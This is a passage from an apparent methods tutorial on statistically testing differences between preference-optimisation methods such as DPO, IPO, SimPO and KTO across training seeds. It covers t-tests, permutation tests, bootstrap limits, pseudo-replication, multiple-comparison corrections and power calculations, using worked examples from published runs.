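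Dr.DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, scores higher than DPO at all five rates of random label swapping, by 2.9, 3.1, 1.3, 4.2 and 1.8 points. Because all five gaps favour Dr.DPO, together they are stronger evidence of an advantage than any one alone, but the size of that advantage remains uncertain.

### The range depends on the number of runs

Some papers describe variation with a "spread", the range from the lowest score to the highest. For independent, normally distributed scores, this range grows with the number of runs. The table gives it in multiples of the true standard deviation σ.

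| Runs | Average range | Middle 90% of ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 σ | 0.09 σ to 2.77 σ |
| 3 | 1.69 σ | 0.43 σ to 3.31 σ |
| 5 | 2.33 σ | 1.03 σ to 3.86 σ |
| 10 | 3.08 σ | 1.86 σ to 4.47 σ |

Dividing the observed range by the average range for that number of runs, expressed in units of σ, gives an estimate of σ. Suppose one method has a range of 0.6 points over two runs and another has a range of 0.9 points over five. The first method has the smaller range but the larger estimate of σ, at 0.53 points compared with 0.39. The estimates are too imprecise to show which method varies more.

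The last column shows how small the range can be by chance. If a method has a standard deviation of 1 point, the range across three runs will be below 0.43 points 5% of the time, and the range across two runs will be below 0.09 points equally often. A paper that reports a spread therefore needs to state the number of runs.

### Reward models that differ only in their seed

A reward model's accuracy means the same as a DPO model's preference accuracy. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models depend on their seeds. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, using a different seed each time to change the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times on the same preference data, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

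The 25 models had almost equal accuracies on held-out pairs similar to the training data. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, a Reddit summarisation task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They averaged 69.2% on a dialogue task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The reward models agreed much less on which new summary was best. Eisenstein and colleagues had a separate language model write several summaries of each post, then checked which one each reward model scored highest. The next table shows how often two of the largest reward models gave the same summary the highest score.

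| Number of summaries | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

Models from the same pretraining run disagreed about which of two summaries was better 14% of the time. Their accuracies could still be nearly equal. If two models ranked 14% of 2,000 labelled pairs differently, and the disagreements were independent, the standard deviation of their accuracy would be only 0.6 percentage points.

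A reward model that chooses from more answers is also more likely to pick one it has overrated. The choosing model's average score rose from 0.67 for a single summary to 2.88 for the best of 64. Other reward models with the same pretraining seed gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, and those with different pretraining seeds gave them 2.35, so about 11% of the apparent gain disappeared in the first case and 24% in the second. When the team instead used a reward model for reinforcement learning, reward models agreed less as training went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak.

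DPO runs from one SFT checkpoint are more like reward models that share a pretraining seed than reward models that don't, so the larger disagreements between pretraining seeds are a poor estimate of how much the DPO runs disagree. The comparison with reward models is also indirect, because a reward model chooses among answers written by another model, whereas DPO changes the probabilities a model uses to write its own answers.

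Reward models can score the same answer differently even when only a very small part of each is trained. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on a shared, frozen copy of Gemma-2B-IT, updating only the final component, which turns the model's output into a score. On four sets of answers from RewardBench, a test for reward models, the variance of the ten rewards for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14, or standard deviations of roughly 1.7 to 3.7 reward units. The paper rules out constant offsets as the only difference between the models, but part of the variance could still come from differences in scale. A model whose rewards were exactly twice another's would still rank the answers in the same order.

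### From preference accuracy to win rate

A small spread in preference accuracy between runs may not imply a small spread in win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this. It argues that an evaluation grounded in preference data must account for both which answers people prefer and how often the model produces them, and it proves that only a form of win rate does both. Preference accuracy accounts for which answers people prefer in a fixed set of pairs, but not for how often the model would produce those answers or any others.

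The paper also shows that a model can get better at ranking the answers in the dataset while shifting probability towards worse answers outside it. In an invented example, a prompt has three possible answers of equal length. A is better than B, and B is better than C, but the dataset contains only the pair A and B.

| Model | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss (β = 0.1) | Win rate against reference |
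|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Run 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.668 | 54% |
| Run 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.640 | 34% |

The win rate assumes a judge who always picks the better answer and counts identical answers as half a win. Both runs rank A above B by either implicit reward, so both have an accuracy of 100%. Run 2 has the lower loss, but its win rate is 20 points below run 1's because it produces C most of the time. Real runs from the same checkpoint and data would probably shift in more similar ways. The example proves only that runs with equal accuracy can have very different win rates. Chen, Malladi and colleagues do note from earlier work that DPO sometimes lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and the lost probability must then go to answers outside the data.

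Chen, Malladi and colleagues also tracked ranking accuracy and win rate through one epoch of DPO training on Pythia 2.8B. They estimated the win rate from 500 answers, which gives a standard error of up to 2.2 points. Both measures rose at first, but once the weights had moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though held-out loss was still declining. A similar pattern appeared when they varied the influence of the reference model in the loss. These results concern ranking accuracy rather than DPO's own preference accuracy, and they compare checkpoints and settings rather than seeds. Even so, they show that a given change in accuracy does not imply a fixed change in win rate, since the relationship changed direction within a single run.

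Meng and colleagues found the same kind of divergence with SimPO's own reward. As they increased the margin γ, held-out accuracy increased, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. Higher accuracy on one set of preference pairs may also not carry over to another. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, one variant had 82.0% accuracy on UltraFeedback and scored 75.4 on RewardBench, while another had 71.0% accuracy on UltraFeedback and scored 76.3 on RewardBench.

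Random decoding also adds noise to win rates, but not to preference accuracy. In the earlier example of a model with an average win rate of 45% on AlpacaEval 2, this noise alone has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Two identical models would have the same preference accuracy but could easily differ by a point or two in win rate.

*Learning Where It Matters* compares its proposed method, GAPO, with SimPO on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Over training seeds 1, 2 and 3, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 38.19 ± 0.48 for GAPO and 33.83 ± 1.40 for SimPO (mean ± standard deviation, calculated with n − 1). SimPO's standard deviation is about 2.9 times GAPO's, but with three runs each, a ratio at least this large in either direction would occur in about 21% of cases even if the true spreads were equal. The paper's preference accuracies come from Pythia and are reported without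 a spread across seeds, so they cannot show whether accuracy and win rate vary together between seeds.

To find out, a team would have to measure both on every run and do more than a handful of runs. With only three runs, two unrelated, normally distributed measures would have a correlation above 0.99 or below −0.99 about 9% of the time. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must exceed 0.997 in absolute value with three runs, 0.88 with five and 0.63 with ten.

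## Testing whether two methods differ

A significance test calculates the *p-value*, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good. It is not the probability that the methods are equally good. Researchers usually call a gap significant when p is below 0.05, so about one in twenty comparisons of equally good methods will produce a false positive.

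Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give an example of a false positive from reinforcement learning. They compared two sets of runs of the same algorithm on a simulated running task, with five seeds per set, and a standard test gave p = 0.031.

### Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test divides the gap between two means by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1} + \dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

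Here x̄ is a method's mean, s its standard deviation and n its number of runs. The degrees of freedom ν reflect how precisely the runs estimate the spread. When ν is small, t must be larger to reach the same p-value.

In Li's corrected runs on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, IPO scored 52.54, 52.16 and 52.01 on GSM8K with seeds 42, 123 and 456, and DPO scored 49.58, 49.43 and 48.22. IPO's mean is 3.16 points higher. The variances are 0.075 for IPO and 0.556 for DPO, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.075/3 + 0.556/3) = 0.46. This gives t = 6.9 with 2.5 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.011.

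Student's t-test assumes that both methods have the same true variance, and pools the two sample variances into one estimate. When both methods have the same number of runs, t is the same as in Welch's test, but the degrees of freedom rise to n_A + n_B − 2, here 4, and the p-value falls to 0.002. There is little reason to expect two loss functions to produce equal variances, so Welch's test is the safer default, and Colas and colleagues recommend it.

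Both versions assume that the runs are independent and that their scores are roughly normal. Three runs are too few to check normality, and that assumption fails badly if training sometimes collapses, as it seems to have done for RoBERTa on the RTE task.

To see how much such problems matter, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often the groups differed significantly. With Welch's test, this happened slightly more than 5% of the time, perhaps because the scores clustered around two values instead of one. They advise setting the significance threshold somewhat below 0.05 to allow for this.

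### Pairing runs by seed

If two methods use the same seeds, and each seed gives both the same data order, a researcher can compare them seed by seed. The paired t-test uses only the differences D between the two scores for each seed:

$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \nu = n-1, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(D) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

A paired t-test assumes that the per-seed differences between the two methods' scores are independent and roughly normal. Pairing makes the estimated difference less variable when the correlation ρ between the scores is positive, because the effect of a data order that helps both methods cancels out. But it also leaves fewer degrees of freedom, two instead of about four with three seeds. If both methods' scores vary equally across seeds, pairing narrows the average 95% interval only when ρ exceeds roughly 0.55 with three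 seeds, 0.3 with five and 0.1 with ten.

IPO's leads over DPO were 2.96, 2.73 and 3.79 points, and the paired test gives p = 0.010, almost the same as Welch's test. For DPO and SimPO, pairing weakens the result, raising the p-value from 0.009 to 0.025. DPO's lead varied between seeds (12.73, 11.37 and 7.13 points) because SimPO had its best score with the seed that gave DPO its worst. Among the ten pairs of methods in these runs, the correlations between scores across seeds range from −0.98 to 0.85. Three seeds often produce such extreme values by chance, so the data do not show whether a shared data order helps.

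Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a case where pairing appears to help in *The Illusion of Diversity*. They proposed VEPO, which adds a bonus to GRPO for correct answers to which the model currently assigns low probability. Their experiment uses reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, not preference optimisation, but the same statistics apply. They trained both methods with seeds 0, 1 and 2 and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks, with 32 sampled answers per problem. The table shows both tests applied to their results, in percentage points.

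| | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| VEPO's gain with each seed | +2.1, +2.4, +2.1 | +2.3, +2.4, +1.9 |
| Standard deviation, GRPO and VEPO | 0.46 and 0.60 | 0.44 and 0.40 |
| Standard deviation of the gains | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Welch's test: mean gain and 95% interval | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 1.0 |
| Paired test: mean gain and 95% interval | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 2.2 ± 0.7 |
| Welch's test: p-value | 0.008 | 0.003 |
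| Paired test: p-value | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Pairing cuts the width of the interval by about two thirds on the smaller model. It also narrows the interval on the larger model, but the p-value rises slightly because very small p-values are harder to reach with two degrees of freedom.

The standard deviations imply correlations of 0.98 and 0.81 between the two methods' scores. With three seeds, unrelated scores would show correlations at least this high 6% and 20% of the time, respectively, so pairing might help less in another experiment. Fu and colleagues conclude that the results across seeds support repeatability, but they make no strong claim of significance.

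Sharing a seed correlates two methods' results only if it gives both methods the same random choices. KTO learns from single answers, so a program may split each pair into two examples. The same seed then shuffles a longer list, and the resulting order is unrelated to the one used for the other method. A method that draws extra random numbers, as SamPO does to select tokens, can also change every later draw from the same generator.

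Two methods' scores may not be correlated across seeds even if the paired runs use the same data order. The two losses can give the same preference pair very different weights, so an order that helps one method may have no effect on the other. In GRPO and similar methods, runs with the same seed use the same problems but soon train on different answers, because each model generates its own. A team that pairs its runs should therefore report the scores for each seed so that readers can calculate the correlation.

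### Permutation tests and their smallest p-value

A permutation test compares two methods without assuming that their scores are normally distributed. If the methods are equivalent, the labels "KTO" and "DPO" are interchangeable between runs. The test therefore recalculates the gap for every way of assigning the labels and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed gap.

KTO scored 51.33, 53.22 and 48.90 in Li's corrected runs, averaging 2.07 points more than DPO. There are 20 ways to label three of the six scores KTO and the other three DPO. KTO leads by at least 2.07 points in three of them and trails by at least that much in another three. The two-sided permutation p-value is therefore 6/20 = 0.30, close to the 0.23 from Welch's test.

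For paired runs, a permutation test flips the signs of the per-seed differences between the two methods. Three seeds give 2³ = 8 possible sign patterns, and the p-value is the share of patterns that produce an average difference at least as far from zero as the observed average.

In a permutation test, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is two divided by the number of arrangements, because the most extreme result has an equally extreme counterpart in the opposite direction.

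| Runs per method | Ways to divide the runs | Smallest p, unpaired | Sign patterns | Smallest p, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 64 | 0.031 |

With three runs per method, a two-sided test that assumes no shape for the distribution of scores cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however large the gap. All three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, but p is still 0.10. VEPO gained with every seed, but its paired p-value is 0.25 on both models. The t-tests reach smaller values because they use the size of the gap relative to the spread, which requires assuming a shape for the distribution. When a t-test on three runs gives p = 0.01, much of that certainty comes from the assumption.

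The unpaired permutation test assumes that if two methods do not differ, their scores have the same distribution, including the same spread. If two methods have equal means but very different spreads, the test can produce too many false positives, particularly with unequal numbers of runs. The paired permutation test assumes that if the methods do not differ, the differences between paired scores are distributed symmetrically around zero.

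### Bootstrapping three runs

The bootstrap is popular because it doesn't require a formula for the distribution of the scores. Colas and colleagues use it much as Arena-Hard does for its intervals, but they resample each method's runs instead of judgments, and recalculate the difference between the two means each time. The difference counts as significant if its 95% interval excludes zero.

The bootstrap assumes that the observed runs represent the full range of possible runs, which three runs cannot do. There are 3³ = 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs from three with replacement. One draw repeats the lowest score three times and another repeats the highest, each with a probability of 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% bootstrap interval cuts off at each end. The interval for the mean of three runs therefore always extends exactly from the lowest score to the highest.

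For DPO, the nominal 95% interval from the lowest to the highest of the three scores is 48.22 to 49.58, whereas the t interval is 47.2 to 50.9. If scores are symmetrical around the long-run mean, all three runs fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so the nominal 95% interval contains the mean only 75% of the time.

With few runs, bootstrap confidence intervals are too narrow for two reasons. The bootstrap in effect divides by n instead of n − 1 when estimating the variance, which makes the interval 18% too narrow with three runs. It also ignores the uncertainty in the estimated spread, which the t-test accounts for with a larger multiplier. When two methods have three runs each and equal true spreads, these errors raise the false positive rate to almost 20%. With five runs each, the same calculation gives about 12%, and Colas and colleagues measured about 10% in their experiment.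 They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

The next table shows all the tests on the same six runs of IPO and DPO.

| Test | p-value | 95% interval for IPO's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | 0.011 | 1.5 to 4.8 |
| Student's t-test, pooled variance | 0.002 | 1.9 to 4.4 |
| Paired t-test | 0.010 | 1.8 to 4.5 |
| Permutation test | 0.10 | – |
| Paired permutation test | 0.25 | – |
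| Bootstrap | below 0.05 | 2.5 to 4.0 |

The bootstrap interval is less than half as wide as Welch's. This is not a reason to avoid bootstrapping a benchmark's prompts, as Arena-Hard does, because 500 prompts represent the range of similar prompts far better than three runs represent the range of possible runs.

### An eight-point gap with two runs per method

SimPO's lead over KTO in CaveBench, the test of physical reasoning from images, shows how much a result can depend on the choice of assumptions. The two SimPO runs each had 675 correct answers out of 1,180, and the two KTO runs had 564 and 594. SimPO's mean is 8.1 percentage points higher. The standard deviation is zero for SimPO and 1.8 points for KTO, so the standard error of the gap is 1.27 points and t is 6.4 in both versions of the t-test.

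| Test | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test, pooled variance | 2 | 0.02 |
| Welch's t-test | 1 | 0.10 |
| Permutation test | – | 0.33 |

The difference is significant only under the pooled test, which assumes that both methods have the same spread and uses SimPO's observed spread of zero to help estimate it. Welch's formula uses zero as SimPO's own spread, as if its results never varied, so only KTO's two runs are left to estimate run-to-run variation.

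SimPO's runs had equal totals by coincidence, so its true spread is not zero. If its runs had differed by as many answers as KTO's, with the same mean, Welch's p-value would have dropped from 0.10 to 0.046, and the comparison would have become significant because SimPO was less consistent.

An eight-point gap is still good reason to think SimPO did better than KTO in this set-up, since KTO's two runs were only 2.5 points apart. But the p-value depends almost entirely on an assumption that four runs are too few to test. Two more runs per method would help far more in determining whether the methods differ than choosing between formulas would.

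### Why 3 runs on 805 prompts are not 2,415 observations

A team that trains three models per method and tests each on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 has 2,415 judgments for each method. Putting them all into one test is *pseudo-replication*, which means counting repeated measurements of the same thing as if they were independent.

The judgments are not independent, for two reasons. All the answers from one run come from the same weights, so a good run has better results on many prompts at once. All three runs also answer the same prompts, so a hard prompt lowers three results. Li's original runs are an extreme case because the three DPO models were identical. Pooling their answers to 1,319 problems would have produced 3,957 observations, two thirds of them copies, and the apparent standard error would have fallen from 1.4 to 0.8 points without any new information.

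A statistical model with separate effects for runs and prompts avoids the error. For method *i*, run *r* and prompt *p*, it describes each result as

$$y_{irp} = \mu_i + a_p + b_{ip} + c_{ir} + e_{irp}$$

Here μ_i is the method's long-run mean and a_p is how easy the prompt is for every method. The term b_ip is how much the prompt suits this method in particular, c_ir is how good this run is overall, and e_irp is the remaining variation, for example from decoding. With *n* runs per method and *m* shared prompts, the variance of the gap between two methods is

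$$2\left(\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}\right)$$

The general difficulty of the prompts, a_p, cancels. The naive test compares the two methods prompt by prompt over 2,415 pairs and treats the run effect σ_c² as zero.

Suppose two equally good methods both have the win probabilities of the earlier invented example, where the prediction variance (here σ_e²) was 0.125. The naive standard error of the gap is 1.0 point. The table shows the effect of adding different amounts of variation between runs, with three runs per method.

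| Prompts | Standard deviation between runs | Naive standard error | True standard error | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 805 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 805 | 1 point | 1.0 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 805 | 2 points | 1.0 | 1.9 | 30% |
| 8,050 | 2 points | 0.3 | 1.7 | 70% |

In the last row, using ten times as many prompts makes the naive test much worse, because more prompts shrink the naive standard error but don't change the variation between runs. Only more runs can reduce the effect of that variation on the comparison.

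The simplest safe method is to calculate one score for each run and compare the three scores from each method using Welch's test. The result applies only to these 805 prompts, whereas the full model also accounts for the choice of prompts. A logistic version of that model is more suitable for clear wins and losses. Like every other method, though, the full model has difficulty with few runs. If the runs score alike by chance, the software may estimate σ_c² as zero, and the analysis quietly reverts to the naive one.

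Questions within a benchmark can also depend on each other. Lin and colleagues normally took six CaveBench questions from each simulated episode, and the longer questions contain the same events as the shorter ones. A test across questions should therefore treat the episode as the unit, for example by bootstrapping whole episodes.

The VEPO study separates variation across problems from variation between training runs. On 441 problems that both methods could solve, Fu and colleagues compared the number of distinct solution strategies among eight correct answers. VEPO had 0.37 more strategies per problem, with a bootstrap interval from 0.24 to 0.50 and a permutation p-value below 0.0001. The permutation test randomly flips the sign of each problem's difference, so it has 441 units and can reach very small p-values. The result is strong evidence about the sampled answers, but it does not include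 variation between training runs. Fu and colleagues state that their three training seeds measure a different uncertainty.

### Nineteen alternatives tested against DPO

Testing more methods against a baseline produces more false positives. In the largest experiment of this kind, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each, and tested all 100 models on GSM8K. Some alternatives change the shape of the loss, while others drop the reference model or give certain pairs more weight. The table lists every method, with the p-value of Welch's test against DPO.

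| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| CalDPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.22 |
| GPO | 50.98 | 2.41 | +1.21 | 0.44 |
| RobustDPO | 50.89 | 2.13 | +1.12 | 0.44 |
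| CDPO | 50.72 | 1.89 | +0.96 | 0.49 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| ODPO | 48.37 | 3.20 | −1.39 | 0.45 |
| APO | 48.07 | 2.73 | −1.70 | 0.32 |
| EXO | 47.52 | 2.92 | −2.24 | 0.21 |
| FocalPO | 47.04 | 3.27 | −2.73 | 0.17 |
| RDPO | 46.79 | 2.47 | −2.97 | 0.08 |
| BetaDPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
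| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

Four methods have p-values below 0.05. If all 19 alternatives were as good as DPO, on average about one would still have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The comparisons also all use the same five DPO runs. If those runs scored low by chance, every alternative would look better against DPO than it is, so false positives tend to occur together.

Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/19 = 0.0026. This keeps the probability of any false positive in the whole sweep at 5% or less. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at this threshold. It performs worse, though it used β = 0.1, far below its usual values.

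Holm's method gives the same protection as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. SimPO passes, but the procedure stops at ORPO, whose p-value of 0.013 exceeds the second threshold of 0.0028. The two corrections agree here because Holm's method gains little when few results are significant.

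If Li had named ORPO against DPO as the only comparison before training anything, the threshold would have been 0.05 and ORPO's lead would have been significant. That choice can't be made after seeing the table, because ORPO stands out there as the best of 19. If all the alternatives equalled DPO and the tests were independent, 23% of such sweeps would produce at least one p-value this small. A paper that proposes a new method can legitimately use the single comparison if it fixes the method, the baseline and the benchmark in advance.

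How many tests count as one family is partly a matter of judgment. In the corrected runs, Li trained four methods besides DPO. Welch's test against DPO gives p-values of 0.0009 for SFT, 0.009 for SimPO, 0.011 for IPO and 0.23 for KTO. With four comparisons the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0125, so IPO's 3.2-point lead over DPO is significant. It would not be if the family also included the sweep's 19 tests. The result depends on assuming normality with three runs per method, but it is a reason for caution about the paper's summary that no variant beats DPO.

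A non-significant difference is not evidence that a method brings no gain. The ordinary 95% interval for ORPO's lead is 1.3 to 6.9 points, but at the corrected level it widens to about −2 to +10, which includes gains that would count as large in most papers. Five runs per method, with this much spread and this many comparisons, are too few to identify a winner, so the data do not support Li's conclusion that changes to the loss function have negligible effects. A permutation test could not have found a significant difference whatever the results, because with five runs per method its smallest possible p-value is 0.008, above the corrected threshold of 0.0026.

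### What varied between the five seeds?

All these p-values compare a gap with the spread between seeds, and the paper's 23 March 2026 version is inconsistent about what caused that spread. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final loss was identical across all five seeds, although accuracy varied for every method. The paper attributes the identical losses to the same sampler fault as in the original runs.

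One explanation is that each method had a single trained model, which was scored five times under an evaluation that varied. The tests would then compare individual models and could not show how much results vary with retraining. But ordinary decoding noise is too small to account for the spread. If every answer were an independent coin flip, the standard deviation over 1,319 problems would be at most 1.4 points, and 18 of the 20 methods exceed that. Even if the 12 methods in question were those with the smallest spreads, their typical standard deviation would be 1.8 points. Something would have had to shift the results on many problems together, such as a change in the example problems in the prompt.

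The scores suggest that the seeds did affect training. Four methods appear in all three of Li's experiments at this model size. The table gives their means and sample standard deviations (n − 1 divisor).

| Method | Original runs, one data order | Corrected runs, 3 seeds | Sweep, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.08 ± 0.75 | 49.76 ± 2.27 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.24 ± 0.27 | 52.36 ± 0.75 |
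| KTO | 51.71 | 51.15 ± 2.17 | 50.48 ± 2.11 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 38.67 ± 2.18 | 38.23 ± 2.12 |

If the sweep had the same fault and settings as the original runs, SimPO should have scored 43.44 every time. Its mean was instead 5.2 points lower, close to that of the corrected runs. The spreads for SimPO and KTO also match those of the corrected runs almost exactly. The accuracies therefore appear to come from runs with different data orders.

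In that case, the remark about identical losses may describe an earlier set of runs, or the losses may have been recorded too coarsely to show a difference. A 16-bit number holds only two or three significant digits, and a hinge loss is exactly zero once every pair in a batch has a large enough margin. These are guesses, and four methods provide little evidence.

How to interpret the tests depends on which explanation is right. If the seeds changed the data order for all 20 methods, the p-values are valid comparisons of the methods at the settings Li chose. If they changed training for eight methods and only the evaluation for 12, the standard deviations in the table measure different things, and a Welch test between two of them has no clear interpretation. Missing training variance would make the p-values too small, while extra evaluation noise would make real gains harder to detect.

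SimPO's deficit holds whether or not the original seeds took effect, because the corrected runs reproduced it with seeds that did. The leads of ORPO and DPOP have not been reproduced in this way. Li states that the raw evaluation outputs are public, so they could be compared across seeds. If two seeds of the same method gave word-for-word identical answers to all 1,319 problems, that would strongly suggest the models were identical.

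## How many runs a comparison needs

A test on a few runs can easily miss a real difference between two methods. The probability that it finds the difference is its *power*, which depends on the size of the difference, the standard deviation across runs, the number of runs and the significance threshold. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, so one experiment in five will miss a real difference of the size they planned for.

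### From power to a number of runs

Suppose both methods have the same standard deviation σ and n runs each. The standard error of the gap between their means is then σ√(2/n). With many runs, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference Δ is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap falls short of the threshold half the time, so the power is 50%. Raising the power to 80% takes a true difference 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed value falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. The true difference must therefore be (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n). Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

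$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here z_{α/2} is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_power is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. The formula reduces to about 15.7 σ²/Δ² for 80% power and 21.0 σ²/Δ² for 90%. If the two methods have different standard deviations, the sum of their variances replaces 2σ². Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs, because Δ is squared.

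The formula underestimates how many runs a small experiment needs because it assumes σ is known. A t-test estimates σ from the runs, so its threshold is higher. With three runs per method, the observed gap must exceed 2.78 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96. The next table shows the smallest true difference that a two-sided t-test detects with 80% power, assuming normal scores and equal spreads. The last two columns convert this difference to points for two example values of σ.

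| Runs per method | Simple formula | t-test | Points, if σ = 0.5 | Points, if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 σ | 5.7 σ | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 2.3 σ | 3.1 σ | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 σ | 2.4 σ | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 σ | 2.0 σ | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 σ | 1.3 σ | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.9 σ | 0.9 σ | 0.5 | 1.8 |

Welch's test needs slightly larger differences when there are only a few runs. For planning, adding one or two runs to the simple formula's result is usually close enough. For example, detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 16 runs per method by the formula and 17 with a t-test.

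One typical claim, SamPO's 0.7-point lead over SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, is based on a single run of each method. If both methods had the standard deviation of the three Iterative SamPO runs, 0.57 points, confirming a true difference of 0.7 points would take about 11 runs of each.

A single run per method gives no estimate of σ, the standard deviation across runs, but a reader may have one from another source. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, requires two single runs to differ by more than 2.77σ (1.96 × √2 × σ) before the gap exceeds ordinary variation between seeds. By this rule, SimPO's leads of 3.6 to 4.8 points over the best baselines would be significant if σ were below about 1.3 points for the smallest lead and 1.7 points for the largest. Nobody has published σ for the original set-up.

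Colas and colleagues set out the power calculation for reinforcement learning in 2018. Their example compared two versions of an algorithm on a simulated running task. Five pilot runs of each version gave standard deviations of 1,341 and 990 and a gap of 1,382 in reward. If the true gap was that large, a test with five runs per version had 49% power and needed ten to reach 80%. With ten runs each, the difference was significant. Their calculation is for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs per version for 80% power.

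### When three runs are enough

Three runs per method are enough if the difference is several times the spread. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) proposed CU-DPO, a DPO variant for teaching models to reason, in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*. CU-DPO builds preference pairs from the scores, between 0 and 1, that a judge model gives each solution. The comparison method, binary DPO, uses only labels of better and worse. The team trained seven models with each method, using three seeds (42, 123 and 456), and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems.

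The standard deviations across seeds were 0.3 to 0.5 points. CU-DPO's gains over binary DPO were 3.9 to 4.6 points according to the text, but the table gives 4.5, 5.5 and 4.8 for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1 (8B). The smallest gain is almost eight times the largest standard deviation, far above the 3.1 standard deviations that three runs can detect. For DeepSeek-R1 on the DeepMath problems, CU-DPO scored 69.8 ± 0.3 and binary DPO scored 65.3 ± 0.4. Welch's test gives p of about 0.0002 and a gain of 4.5 ± 0.8 points. More seeds would make this estimate more precise, but three are enough to show that CU-DPO scores higher on these problems with these data and settings.

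Mohsin and colleagues support the result with a "signal-to-noise ratio" of 9.8 to 15.2, which they define as the mean gain divided by the standard deviation. This ratio does not depend on the number of runs, so it is a measure of effect size, not a test statistic. If both methods have the same standard deviation and n runs each, multiplying the ratio by √(n/2) gives a t value with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. A ratio of 9.8 then gives p = 0.01 with two runs per method, p = 0.0003 with three, and a p-value far below one in a billion with ten.

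The paper's own paired t-tests are less convincing. It reports a p-value below 0.0001 for all 21, but with three seeds that requires a t value of at least 100. For the 4.5-point gain on DeepMath, the standard deviation of the three per-seed gains would have to be below 0.08 points. The two methods' scores would have to rise and fall almost exactly together from seed to seed, and the published results don't indicate that they did.

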